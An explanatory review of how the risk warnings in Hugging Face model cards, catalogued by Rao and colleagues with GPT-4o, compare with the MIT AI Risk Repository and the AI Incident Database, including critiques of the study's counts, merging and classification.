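# Risk catalogues compiled from model cards, compared with incident databases and risk repositories

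## Three kinds of record: what developers warn of, what researchers foresee, what has happened

Several groups keep records of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or might do. Developers who publish a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, sometimes attach a warning about what could go wrong with it. Researchers list the dangers they expect from AI in general. Journalists report on what has gone wrong, and volunteers collect the reports in databases.

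*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compiles 2,863 risks from developers' warnings in nearly half a million documents. It compares these warnings with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks that researchers have named, and with the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of incidents drawn mostly from news reports. A close match would suggest that developers already warn of the problems people actually meet. A mismatch may mean that developers are overlooking a danger or that the three records count different things, so interpreting it requires knowing what a single entry in each record represents.

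### Model cards

The developers' warnings come from model cards, short documents that accompany a model and describe its uses, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They complained that the faults of commercial systems came to light only after people had used the systems and suffered from them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such software made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted machine learning to have something like the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish on how their parts perform under different conditions. They proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections, from the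 model's basic details and intended use to test results for different groups of people, ethical considerations and caveats.

Model cards cover risk mainly in the section on ethical considerations, where developers are supposed to state who might suffer harm from the model, how likely the harm is and how large. Developers who cannot tell should write that they considered the question and do not know the answer. The two sample cards in the proposal do not meet this demanding standard. One is for a program that detects smiles in photographs, and its ethical section says only that the faces belong to celebrities and that the model infers nothing new about them. The more useful warnings are in other sections. The section on intended use says that the model is unsuitable for detecting emotions, and the caveats say that nobody had tested it by skin type. Anyone who collects risks from model cards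 therefore has to search well beyond the section on ethical considerations.

Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card is only as accurate as its creator is honest, and they recommended outside audits alongside it.

Most model cards now appear on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models. In July 2024 it held about 766,000 model repositories, 60% of them with a card. Developers can easily find help with writing one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists a Hugging Face guidebook and a web application that builds a card from scratch. The site's template includes a section on bias, risks and limitations, but Hugging Face does not require any particular content, and developers often leave the template's prompt unchanged. Only about one card in seven had a section on risk.

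### Risk, harm and incident

Both research papers and the press often use "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. Rao and colleagues follow the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines risk by the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. For example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded district. Actual harm is a risk that has materialised, and it can be physical, psychological or economic.

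An AI incident, on the OECD's definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

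If the event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions of an AI incident now in use. Some, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, require realised harm, while others also include events that might have caused it. AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. So when Rao and colleagues describe AIID as a record of real-world harms, they are using the term more loosely than the OECD does.

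### What one entry is

| | The catalogue | The repository | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer who published the model | Researchers, companies and public bodies | Journalists, then contributors and volunteer editors |
| Unit | One warning about a named model | One risk named in a published framework | One event |
| Timing | When the developer writes or updates the card | Usually before the harm, sometimes after | After the event |
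| Source | Model cards on Hugging Face | Academic papers and reports | Mostly news reports |
| Size when compared | 37,401 warnings, counting repeats (2,863 distinct risks) | 967 risks | 869 incidents |

The three units differ considerably in size. Rao and colleagues reduced each developer's warning to a short phrase, usually a verb and its object, which they call a risk mention. A repository entry can run to several sentences on moral or legal consequences. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it also includes the source paper's title and authors, a quotation and a page number. (The repository has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.) An AIID entry may rest on one news story or on dozens, and it counts as one incident whether the event hurt one person or thousands. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has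 not settled whether to count a recurring failure once or many times.

The three kinds of record are less neatly ordered in time than the table suggests. Developers often write a card when they release a model, before many people have used it. Yet of the 988 incidents that the AI Incident Database (AIID) sorts by stage, 958 arose after deployment, so a card that nobody updates will miss most of what happens. Researchers sometimes write after the event. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) includes a report from MITRE, an American research organisation, that bases its list of chatbot risks on an analysis of 135 real incidents. Some of the risks that researchers list come from news reports, so any agreement between the repository and AIID is partly built in.

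### Seven domains and three layers

To compare such different entries, Rao and colleagues needed one set of classes for all of them. They used the repository's seven risk domains, which the MIT team had adapted from a taxonomy by researchers at Google DeepMind. The domains divide further into 24 subdomains. An everyday case of each domain might look like this:

1. Discrimination and toxicity. A Google image search for "CEO" returned eleven rows of men before the first woman, who was a Barbie doll (incident 18 in AIID).
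2. Privacy and security. A chatbot repeats a stranger's home address from its training data.
3. Misinformation. A chatbot gives a taxpayer the wrong filing deadline, though nobody meant to deceive anyone.
4. Malicious actors and misuse. A fraudster clones a young man's voice and telephones his grandmother for money.
5. Human-computer interaction, which Rao and colleagues call overreliance and human agency. Someone with chest pains consults a chatbot and does not call an ambulance.
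6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms. An illustrator loses commissions to an image generator, or a data centre strains the local power supply.
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations. A warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers (incident 2 in AIID).

The boundaries between domains are not sharp, especially between the third and the fourth. In 2023 an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the American stock market briefly fell. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of misinformation. In the MIT scheme the classification depends on intent, with false information that a system spreads inadvertently placed in the third domain and deliberate disinformation campaigns in the fourth. A classifier with only a one-line description will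 often have to guess which applies.

Domains sort harms by kind. Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also sort them by where they arise, using three layers. The capability layer covers what the AI system itself can produce and how often it errs. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its output. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, markets and natural environment in which many people use the system at once.

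Their own example is misinformation. Capability tests can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether a label marks them as synthetic. The format also matters. In one set of experiments, users believed false information more readily on video than in text. Whether many such deceptions erode trust in the news depends on how a society shares information and whether it has fact-checking institutions. The same risk can therefore arise at all three layers, and a good result at one does not rule it out at the others.

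A developer can examine the first layer, capability, by running standard tests on a new model, without involving users. Studying the other two, human interaction and systemic effects, requires experiments with people or waiting until the model is widely used. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the published safety tests for generative AI in October 2023, they found that most measured capability and few looked at the other two layers. Model cards probably have the same emphasis.

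### One risk in three records

Rao and colleagues give an example that appears in all three records. Their catalogue contains the entry "outputs realistic faces", from the card of a text-to-video model. As a warning, it lacks detail. It describes a capability that many users of a video model want, without mentioning a victim, a situation, a likelihood or a severity, and it barely counts as a risk under the OECD's definition. Rewriting the card's text into a standard phrase may have removed some detail. Still, a developer who had answered the prompt in the original proposal might have written that fraudsters could use the model to impersonate a trusted professional, that the professional's clients would lose money, and that the likelihood was unknown.

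The repository has a fuller statement on the same subject, from Ferrara's *GenAI Against Humanity* (2023). Ferrara writes that generative AI can produce pictures of nonexistent people who look as if they belong on Facebook, Twitter or Tinder, and that these "synthetic identities are already being used in malicious activities". The statement includes a setting (social media) and a hint of who is at fault, but leaves out what the malicious activities are and whom they hurt. Rao and colleagues object that it too could cover many different misuses, and argue that any standard format for risks should at minimum specify the situation and context in which harm might occur.

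They set these two entries beside a fraud in Canada. According to *Incident 876* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated 24 November 2024, fraudsters used deepfake videos (AI-made imitations of a real person) to impersonate a Toronto immigration lawyer. The fraudsters contacted immigrants over WhatsApp and asked for thousands of dollars for legal services they never provided, exploiting confusion over new immigration rules. AIID lists the lawyer among the victims, along with immigrants in Toronto and in Canada generally, and cites a single report by CTV News. According to the entry's title, immigrants lost the money, but the description mentions only the demand and the aim to defraud, so it is unclear whether anybody paid. The event meets AIID's definition of an incident either way.

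Rao and colleagues give the number 876 to both the Toronto fraud and a deepfake in which the US congressman Rob Wittman appeared to promise military support for Taiwan if the ruling party's candidates won the 2024 election. The Wittman deepfake is *Incident 879* in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The error does not affect the comparison, but the two entries show how rough AIID's labels can be. A machine assigned the labels, listing "AI" as the main cause of the Toronto fraud and "human" as the main cause of the Wittman video, although AIID describes both as deepfakes that people used.

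All three layers play a part in the Toronto case. The first is capability, since the software could convincingly imitate a particular man. The second is the people who received the videos, who were worried about their immigration status and had reason to trust a lawyer's face. The third is a rule change that had just affected many newcomers, which gave the fraudsters a large pool of potential victims. Whoever built the software could see only the first. Similar fraud has continued since then. The OECD's *AI-Generated Lawyer Scams Defraud Immigrants in the U.S.* (2026) describes fake profiles and videos of immigration attorneys on American social media, with victims who lost thousands of dollars and sensitive documents.

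None of this establishes that the model behind "outputs realistic faces" had any part in the Toronto videos. The catalogue entry for the model lists no victims, and the AIID entry lists victims but identifies the AI system only as "deepfake technology". Because they could not match warnings to specific harms, Rao and colleagues compared the records by class, asking, for instance, what share of the entries in each set of records falls under malicious use, or under misinformation. These shares are percentages of what people have written down and cannot be read as rates of harm.

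## How much model cards say about risk

One Hugging Face model card in seven has a section on risk, but most of those sections are blank. In July 2024, only about one card in fifty contained anything substantive about risk. Rao and colleagues describe the one in seven as cards with a completed risk section, which overstates how many were filled in. The lower figure can be worked out from the counts they published for each stage of their search.

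### From 766,000 models to 2,672 texts

Rao and colleagues started with 765,973 model repositories, which are folders that each hold one model's files. Of these, 461,181 contained a card. They searched the cards for sections that mentioned risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, and found such a section in 64,116 cards, or 14% of them.

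In 52,983 of those cards, the risk section still held the template's default text. Another 1,465 lacked substance, some because they only referred the reader to a different card. That left 9,668 cards with statements about what could go wrong, which works out to 15% of the cards with a risk section, 2.1% of all cards and 1.3% of all models.

Rao and colleagues report that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, but most of the duplication came from a blank template. It accounted for 52,983 (86%) of the 61,444 sections removed as duplicates or as empty. Copying was also common among the 9,668 substantive sections, which contained only 2,672 different texts. About 72% of these sections were therefore copies, and the average text appeared on between three and four cards.

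The 37,401 warnings compared with other records of harm include these copies, so a warning that one developer wrote once is counted again for every model whose card reproduces it. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract the warnings from the 9,668 substantive cards, an average of just under four per card.

### What changed after 2022

*What's documented in AI?* examined the 32,111 model cards on the site on 1 October 2022 and found that 17.4% had a limitations section, while 74.3% had a section on training. Of the completed limitations sections, 30% discussed weaknesses in the data and 27% discussed weaknesses in the model, such as a maximum input length. About 12% contained a disclaimer, for example that nobody should use the model as a clinical diagnostic tool.

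Rao and colleagues ran their own search on the same 2022 cards and concluded that risk reporting may have got worse, partly because the share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. That fall is doubtful because they report 5,546 such cards for 2022 (17.3%) in their method description and summary table, but 4,546 (14.2%) in their results. If the lower count is right, the share hardly changed. The higher count is more likely to be right, since it matches the percentage printed beside it and is close to the 17.4% in the earlier study.

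The percentages and averages below are calculations from their counts.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 17.3% or 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Cards with substantive risk text | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| Cards with unique risk text | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Copies among substantive sections | 92% | 72% |
| Warnings per substantive card | 2.3 | 3.9 |

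The discrepancy makes little difference to the share of cards with substantive text. Rao and colleagues count 4,179 such cards in 2022, or 13%. If 5,546 cards had a risk section and only 367 of those sections were empty, as the results section reports, the share would be 16%. Either way, the share had fallen to about 2% by 2024, a much steeper decline than the one they emphasise.

Between the 2022 and 2024 snapshots, the number of model cards with any content about risk more than doubled, and the number of unique risk texts rose eightfold, from 322 to 2,672. But the total number of cards rose fourteenfold, and most of the new ones had no content about risk, so the share with any fell sharply. The share with a risk section stayed roughly steady because the blank template, which was rare in 2022, accounted for more than four in five risk sections by 2024. The average length of the unique texts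 fell from 883 characters to 760.

### Later and independent counts

A separate team got almost the same result for mid-2024. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) studied 456,545 Hugging Face projects that were ready for use in June of that year. They found the risk sections with a scanning tool from Hugging Face's ethics team and removed placeholder text. Only 2.2% of the projects still had any risk documentation, while 15.9% had an evaluation of the model's performance. Their percentage includes projects without a card, so it is better to compare counts. The 2.2% is about 10,000 projects, and Rao and colleagues found 9,668 cards a month later.

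The site has since grown to about four times that size. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3,030,698 models in September 2026, 66.4% of them with a card. That share could include nearly empty cards, because the study checked only that the file existed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a card of eleven characters in a 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million models, where the median card was about 240 words.

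Newer studies of what the cards contain cover selected models, and their results are much higher. The largest, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of those on the site. In software, a bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a program, and the AI version adds training data, licences and known limitations. The study used a program to build this list from each model's card and files. The technical limitations field had an entry for 16.7% of models, and the safety-risk assessment field had one for 9.8%.

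The figure is higher still among the most popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had what they call safety-specific fields. They searched for keywords from a risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found terms about information security for 288 models, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and terms about harmful bias for 183. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports similar levels for 100 cards of varied models, with about 65% covering safety evaluation and about 60% covering bias, though often superficially.

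| Source | Cards or models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable projects, June 2024 | Risk text other than placeholders | 2.2% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | A risk section | 13.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | The same cards | A risk section with substance | 2.1% |
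| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 varied cards, 2025 | Some coverage of safety evaluation | about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields, by keyword | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | An entry for technical limitations | 16.7% |

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the table's rise from 2% in 2024 to 75% in 2026 comes from the choice of models, so it should not be read as a recovery. *What's documented in AI?* applied one rule to every card on the site and found a limitations section in 17.4% of all cards, but in 39% of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded models. Only about 2% of cards in the 2024 snapshot had any substantive text on risk, so the 65% in *AI Transparency Atlas* must come from an unusually well-documented set, a looser standard or both.

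Estimates also depend on how risk text is identified. Keyword searches can overcount, because a safety keyword can appear in a passage that warns of nothing, such as one that names a test. The bill-of-materials program undercounts. It found no statement of ethical considerations or intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many cards have a section on uses, so it probably failed to detect such statements. Its results for limitations and safety may be too low for the same reason.

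Whether a placeholder counts as an answer can change the result severalfold, as in the drop from 13.9% to 2.1% on the same cards. Erfan and colleagues found the same problem in the field for a general description of the model. The field was almost always filled in, but only 211 entries (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text. They did not report a similar check on the fields for limitations and safety.

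Both the 2% and the 75% figures are correct. The 2% figure describes developers, most of whom publish a model that few people will ever use. Someone who downloads a model is much more likely to see a warning, because downloads are concentrated in models that have cards. In October 2022 fewer than half of the models had a card, but according to *What's documented in AI?* those models received 90.5% of all downloads. The warnings may not be very useful, however. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", and omit how the model was tested, what failures were found and what kinds of attack defeat its safeguards.

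### Who writes about risk

Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its card (downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation). The wording varied by developer: cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Qwen models made up 19% of the 500, so one company's documentation habits can determine what users learn about nearly a fifth of these models.

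This is compatible with the higher figure for the top 100 in 2022. All 500 models are popular, so we cannot learn from comparing them how they differ from the millions that hardly anyone downloads.

Chakraborti and colleagues looked for other predictors of risk documentation in a group of open-source projects whose size and training data were public. (The number of projects is 7,902 in the abstract but 7,092 in the text and tables.) These developers were more open than most, and 7.9% of them documented risks. After adjusting for the model's size, age, popularity and type of developer, projects that reported an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of documenting risks, and those that reported carbon emissions from training had almost nine times the odds.

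Testing a model must make developers aware of its faults in some cases, but the result for carbon emissions suggests a simpler explanation, that careful developers probably fill in the whole card. Measuring a model's electricity use does not reveal its biases. The bill-of-materials data also fit this explanation. Erfan and colleagues found an entry for limitations in 49% of models that both cited a research paper and named their training data, and in 7% of models that did neither.

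By contrast, projects with higher test scores were less likely to document risks. Of the projects above, 789 had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which until June 2024 ranked language models by their average score on six standard tests. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for rank draws attention away from everything the ranking doesn't measure. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because only about 70 of the 789 models (8.7%) had any risk documentation.

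A model's subject made no significant difference in either group to whether its developers wrote about risk. This was true even of medical and financial models, whose errors can do far more damage.

### Why so many sections stay empty

The template is the most obvious cause. Hugging Face introduced an updated version in its *Hub documentation*. This version comes with the site's software library, and some training tools use it to create a card automatically. Chakraborti and colleagues list the stock phrases that result, including "More information needed". Another is a statement that users should be aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations, without naming any. A search for those words will count this statement as a risk section.

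*What's documented in AI?* reports that in 2022, software wrote 85% of the environmental impact sections in the model cards it studied. This was possible because a tool can track emissions from training as it happens. Risk sections are harder to automate well because no tool can measure in the same way what might go wrong once people use a model.

Rao and colleagues offer a different explanation for the decline. They suspect that newer models are often fine-tuned versions of older ones (trained further for a particular purpose) and reuse the original risk section. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, note that the cards of fine-tuned, merged and compressed models often extend the card of the model they derive from. This would explain many of the copies among the substantive sections, but it cannot explain the fall from 13% to 2%, because a card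 that inherits a real warning still has one.

Laufer and colleagues found that model cards become shorter over successive generations of derived models and contain more template and automatically generated text. A single model can have many descendants. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 across five generations when they took their snapshot. Some warnings are presumably lost along the way, and those that remain describe the original model and may be out of date for a retrained version.

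The section on bias, risks and limitations is also hard to write. Participants in Hugging Face's user studies named it as the longest and most challenging part of the card. In Hugging Face's annotated template, the developer helps with limitations, a "sociotechnic", who considers the model's effects on society, writes about bias and risks, and a project organiser describes the intended uses. But individuals contributed 88% of the usable projects that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, and a hobbyist who publishes a model alone has to fill all of these roles or leave the section blank.

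It is unclear whether writing a detailed model card increases a model's downloads. In an experiment for *What's documented in AI?*, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models. Downloads of the other 26 rose no more than those of comparable models without a new card, possibly because the test overlapped with Thanksgiving.

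Most developers are not required to describe risks in a model card. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) notes that developers may publish a model without any card. Chae and colleagues point out that the rules on disclosing safety risks in the European Union's AI Act and in California law apply mainly to models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power, whose makers tend to publish separate and much longer reports.

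The AI Act does require documentation from providers of other general-purpose models, but according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, providers of free open-source models below the threshold for "systemic risk" need to supply only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. In September 2026, only 1,012 of about two million model cards mentioned the Act, mostly in a sentence or two about who was responsible for complying with it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers are relying on the open-source exemption and that some do not qualify. The exemption applies only to models that anyone may use and modify freely and whose architecture and use the developer has described.

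## How risks are extracted, merged and classified

Rao and colleagues considered 2,672 risk texts too many to code by hand, so they had GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, do most of the coding, and they checked samples of its output. The procedure has five steps.

| Step | Input | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 461,181 model cards | A program finds sections on risk by keyword and drops copies | 2,672 texts |
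| 2. Extraction | One text | GPT-4o rewrites each warning as a short phrase | Risk mentions |
| 3. Automatic merging | All risk mentions | A program deletes duplicates and near-duplicates | 3,588 risks |
| 4. Classification | One risk | GPT-4o picks a domain and subdomain three times, and the majority wins | One label per risk |
| 5. Manual merging | 3,588 labelled risks | Two researchers remove the remaining duplicates | 2,863 risks |

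Merging determines the size of the catalogue but doesn't affect the comparison with other records, because that comparison includes the repeats. The comparison depends on how GPT-4o phrased each warning and which domain it assigned the warning to.

### From a paragraph to a phrase

An invented example shows what each step does. Suppose the card of a speech recognition model has this section:

> **Limitations.** This model turns English speech into text. In our tests it got 18% of words wrong for Scottish speakers and 9% for everyone else. About once an hour it writes a sentence that nobody said, which in a medical note could mean a wrong dose. It may also reproduce biases in its training data, but we have not tested for this. A person should check every transcript before it is used in a clinic.

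The keyword search finds this section by its heading. It would probably have missed the same text under "Known issues", which is not a search term.

GPT-4o then classifies whether the section discusses AI risks and ways to reduce them. The possible labels are yes, no and unclear, and it extracts nothing unless the label is yes. Even cards with their own risk text can yield no risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts risk reports for developers and draws on the same 2,672 cards. A similar extraction for that paper, run on the 267 most downloaded of these cards, found risks in only 215.

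If the answer is yes, GPT-4o copies out the relevant sentences word for word and marks each as a risk, a mitigation or a mix of both. It then rewrites every distinct risk as a verb, an object and, where the reason is not obvious, an explanation. The phrase can have at most 20 words and has to make sense to readers who know little about AI. For the invented card, the result might look like this:

| The card's warning | Likely phrase | Information lost |
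|---|---|---|
| 18% of words wrong for Scottish speakers, 9% for others | Underperforms on Scottish accents | The size of the gap |
| A made-up sentence about once an hour, with a possible wrong dose | Adds sentences nobody said, causing dosage errors in medical notes | How often it happens |
| Possible bias from training data, untested | Reproduces biases in its training data | That nobody has tested for it |

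The advice to check every transcript becomes a separate mitigation and does not enter the catalogue as a risk.

Rao and colleagues' prompt for this step opens with the OECD's definition of risk, but the output format has no field for probability or severity. GPT-4o could include a number in the explanation, though the prompt doesn't instruct it to. The catalogue does retain some technical figures, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

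The prompt also bans the word "potentially". One of its examples of bad output begins "Potentially undermines the right to privacy", and the corrected version changes only the opening, to "Undermines". Dropping that word does little harm, because every entry in a list of risks is only a possibility, but other hedges tend to disappear too. In the invented card, the developer measured one fault, observed another and only suspected a third, but all three phrases have the same form, so a reader of the catalogue could not tell which rest on evidence.

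For *RiskRAG*, Rao and colleagues interviewed 16 AI developers, who asked for risks in a clear structure that they could take in quickly. One remarked that "people have short attention spans". A phrase such as "underperforms on non-English languages" meets that need well. Because the phrases don't include likelihood or severity, *RiskRAG* ranks risks by how many example uses of the model each one applies to, and gives priority to risks that have already caused an incident.

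The repository has the same gap. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The AI Risk Repository* that they could not record the likelihood or severity of the risks they collected. Without this information, a minor nuisance and a catastrophe each count as one entry in both collections.

### Merging phrases that say the same thing

Many developers give the same warning in slightly different words. After removing exact duplicates, Rao and colleagues compared the remaining phrases by spelling and by meaning.

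The spelling comparison gives each pair of phrases a score from 0 to 100. In a common version, the score is 100 × 2M/T, where T is the total number of characters in the two phrases and M is the number of characters that match in the same order. The meaning comparison uses an embedding model, a program that turns each phrase into a long list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows, and is 1 if the arrows point the same way. Rao and colleagues treated two phrases as duplicates if they scored at least 75 on spelling and more than 0.85 on meaning, and kept the longer phrase. They set these thresholds using 5% of the data.

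Requiring both scores prevents only some mistakes. Suppose another card produced the phrase "Underperforms on Irish accents". It has 30 characters, the phrase about Scottish accents has 33, and 28 of them match, so the spelling score is 100 × 56/63, or about 89. The embedding model may well score the pair above 0.85 too, since both phrases are about British and Irish accents. The program would then delete the warning about Irish speakers because it is the shorter phrase.

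Comparing phrases by spelling is at least as likely to leave duplicates in the catalogue as to merge different risks. "Makes more errors on Scottish speech" means the same as "Underperforms on Scottish accents", but their spelling similarity score is only about 61, so both phrases stay.

Rao and colleagues checked a sample, found that the automatic method was only "partially effective", and went through the list by hand. The first author read the risks in each subdomain and, where several were very similar, kept only the most informative. The second author checked the deletions, and the two discussed any disagreements. They tried to preserve details about particular models and datasets. The manual review removed another 725 risks, or 20%, but it could not restore anything that the program had already deleted.

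Sorting by subdomain made the work manageable, but the labels then affected the merging. If GPT-4o had placed one of the two phrases about Scottish speech under discrimination and the other under technical failure, the reviewer would have seen them in separate groups and been less likely to notice that they were duplicates. The figure of 2,863 "unique" risks is therefore approximate and could be too high or too low.

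### Choosing one domain

To classify each risk, GPT-4o receives the short phrase and the definitions of the repository's domains and subdomains, but not the sentence it copied from the card earlier. It classifies AIID's incidents the same way, but from their full descriptions, which usually mention who did what to whom. GPT-4o therefore has much less information about a developer's warning than about an incident.

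It has to choose exactly one domain, "without overlap" in the words of the prompt, and then a subdomain within it. For the invented card this is harder than it sounds. The made-up sentences in medical notes could be misinformation, a technical failure or a case of people relying too much on a machine. The phrase about Scottish accents fits two subdomains almost equally well:

- Unequal performance across groups (in the domain of discrimination and toxicity) covers systems whose accuracy depends on a person's membership of a group.
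- Lack of capability or robustness (in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations) covers systems that do not work reliably under varying conditions.

Lower accuracy on Scottish accents can be seen as a failure under a particular condition or as discrimination against a group, and the verb in the risk phrase may determine how it is classified. Rao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve the developer's meaning. For example, if a model card reports that a model does not work in a particular setting, the phrase should use "underperforms" and not "discriminates". This is a sensible way to avoid accusing developers of something they did not write, but it also means that the domain can depend on the developer's vocabulary. The same fault will probably be counted as a technical failure if an engineer reports "lower accuracy on Scottish accents" and as discrimination if the engineer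 reports "bias against Scottish speakers".

These are the two largest domains in the catalogue, so the choice of verb could noticeably affect their relative sizes. Rao and colleagues do not report how many entries depend on that choice.

### Why three runs

GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses words, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. Rao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the extraction step to limit variation, but this does not guarantee identical results. *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to measure cultural values in language models, cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how the computer grouped requests for processing, and after the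 company changed this, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

To get stable labels, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each risk three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. If all three runs disagree, the rule produces no label. Voting reduces chance variation, but it cannot correct a mistake that GPT-4o makes every time.

A majority vote over three runs can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose GPT-4o classifies phrases like the one about Scottish accents as technical failure in 60% of runs and as discrimination in the other 40%. The probability that technical failure wins at least two runs out of three is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Out of 1,000 such phrases, a single run with some randomness would put about 600 under technical failure, a vote would put about 650 there, and a run at temperature zero would put nearly all of them there. *GYROval*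 quotes a similar warning from a researcher named Miller, that lowering the temperature may reduce variance only "by injecting bias into the estimator".

### How accurate the labels are

Rao and colleagues report four checks. The ranges in the table, calculated from their figures, show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the reported rate because of sample size.

| What they checked | Compared with | Result | 95% range |
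|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Human annotation of 50 cards | 90% agreement | 79–96% |
| Classification | Human labels for 50 risks | 84% agreement | 71–92% |
| Classification | The repository's human labels | 83% accuracy, macro F1 of 81% | about 81–85% for accuracy |
| Classification | The researchers' own review of the catalogue | Under 1% wrong | Not a sample |

The 84% agreement comes from a sample of only 50, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.84 × 0.16/50). The 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 92% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. GPT-4o might disagree with a human on anywhere from one risk in twelve to more than one in four.

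The extraction result is probably also somewhat inflated. Rao and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly until its output matched human annotations on a test set, and the 90% seems to come from that same process. Results on a test set tend to be too high once researchers have used it to improve the prompt. Rao and colleagues revised the classification prompt in the same way, though the 50 risks behind the 84% may have been a fresh sample. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether GPT-4o missed warnings or invented them.

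The test on the repository is more informative because it is much larger and a different team had assigned the labels. It also includes a second measure, F1, which combines precision and recall for each domain. Precision is the share of the entries GPT-4o placed in the domain that the human coders had also placed there. Recall is the share of the human coders' entries in the domain that GPT-4o also placed there. With precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). For example, if the human coders assign 100 risks to malicious use and GPT-4o assigns 120, of which 90 match, precision is 75%, recall is 90% and F1 is about 82%. The macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all seven domains, so a rare domain counts as much as a common one.

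In this example F1 is respectable, but GPT-4o applies the malicious use label 20% more often than the human coders do. This difference matters because the comparison of the three records uses shares. False positives and false negatives cancel out only if they are equally frequent, and neither accuracy nor F1 shows whether they are.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, got a better result with the same model and the same seven domains. They had GPT-4o summarise the harms described in news articles and then classify the summaries. On 300 summaries that they had labelled themselves, GPT-4o achieved a macro F1 of 0.90. Its lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction. Their prompt had a useful addition, an "other" label for harms that fitted none of the domains. Their material was probably also easier to classify, since GPT-4o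 wrote each summary from the whole article, whereas many of the repository's entries are abstract.

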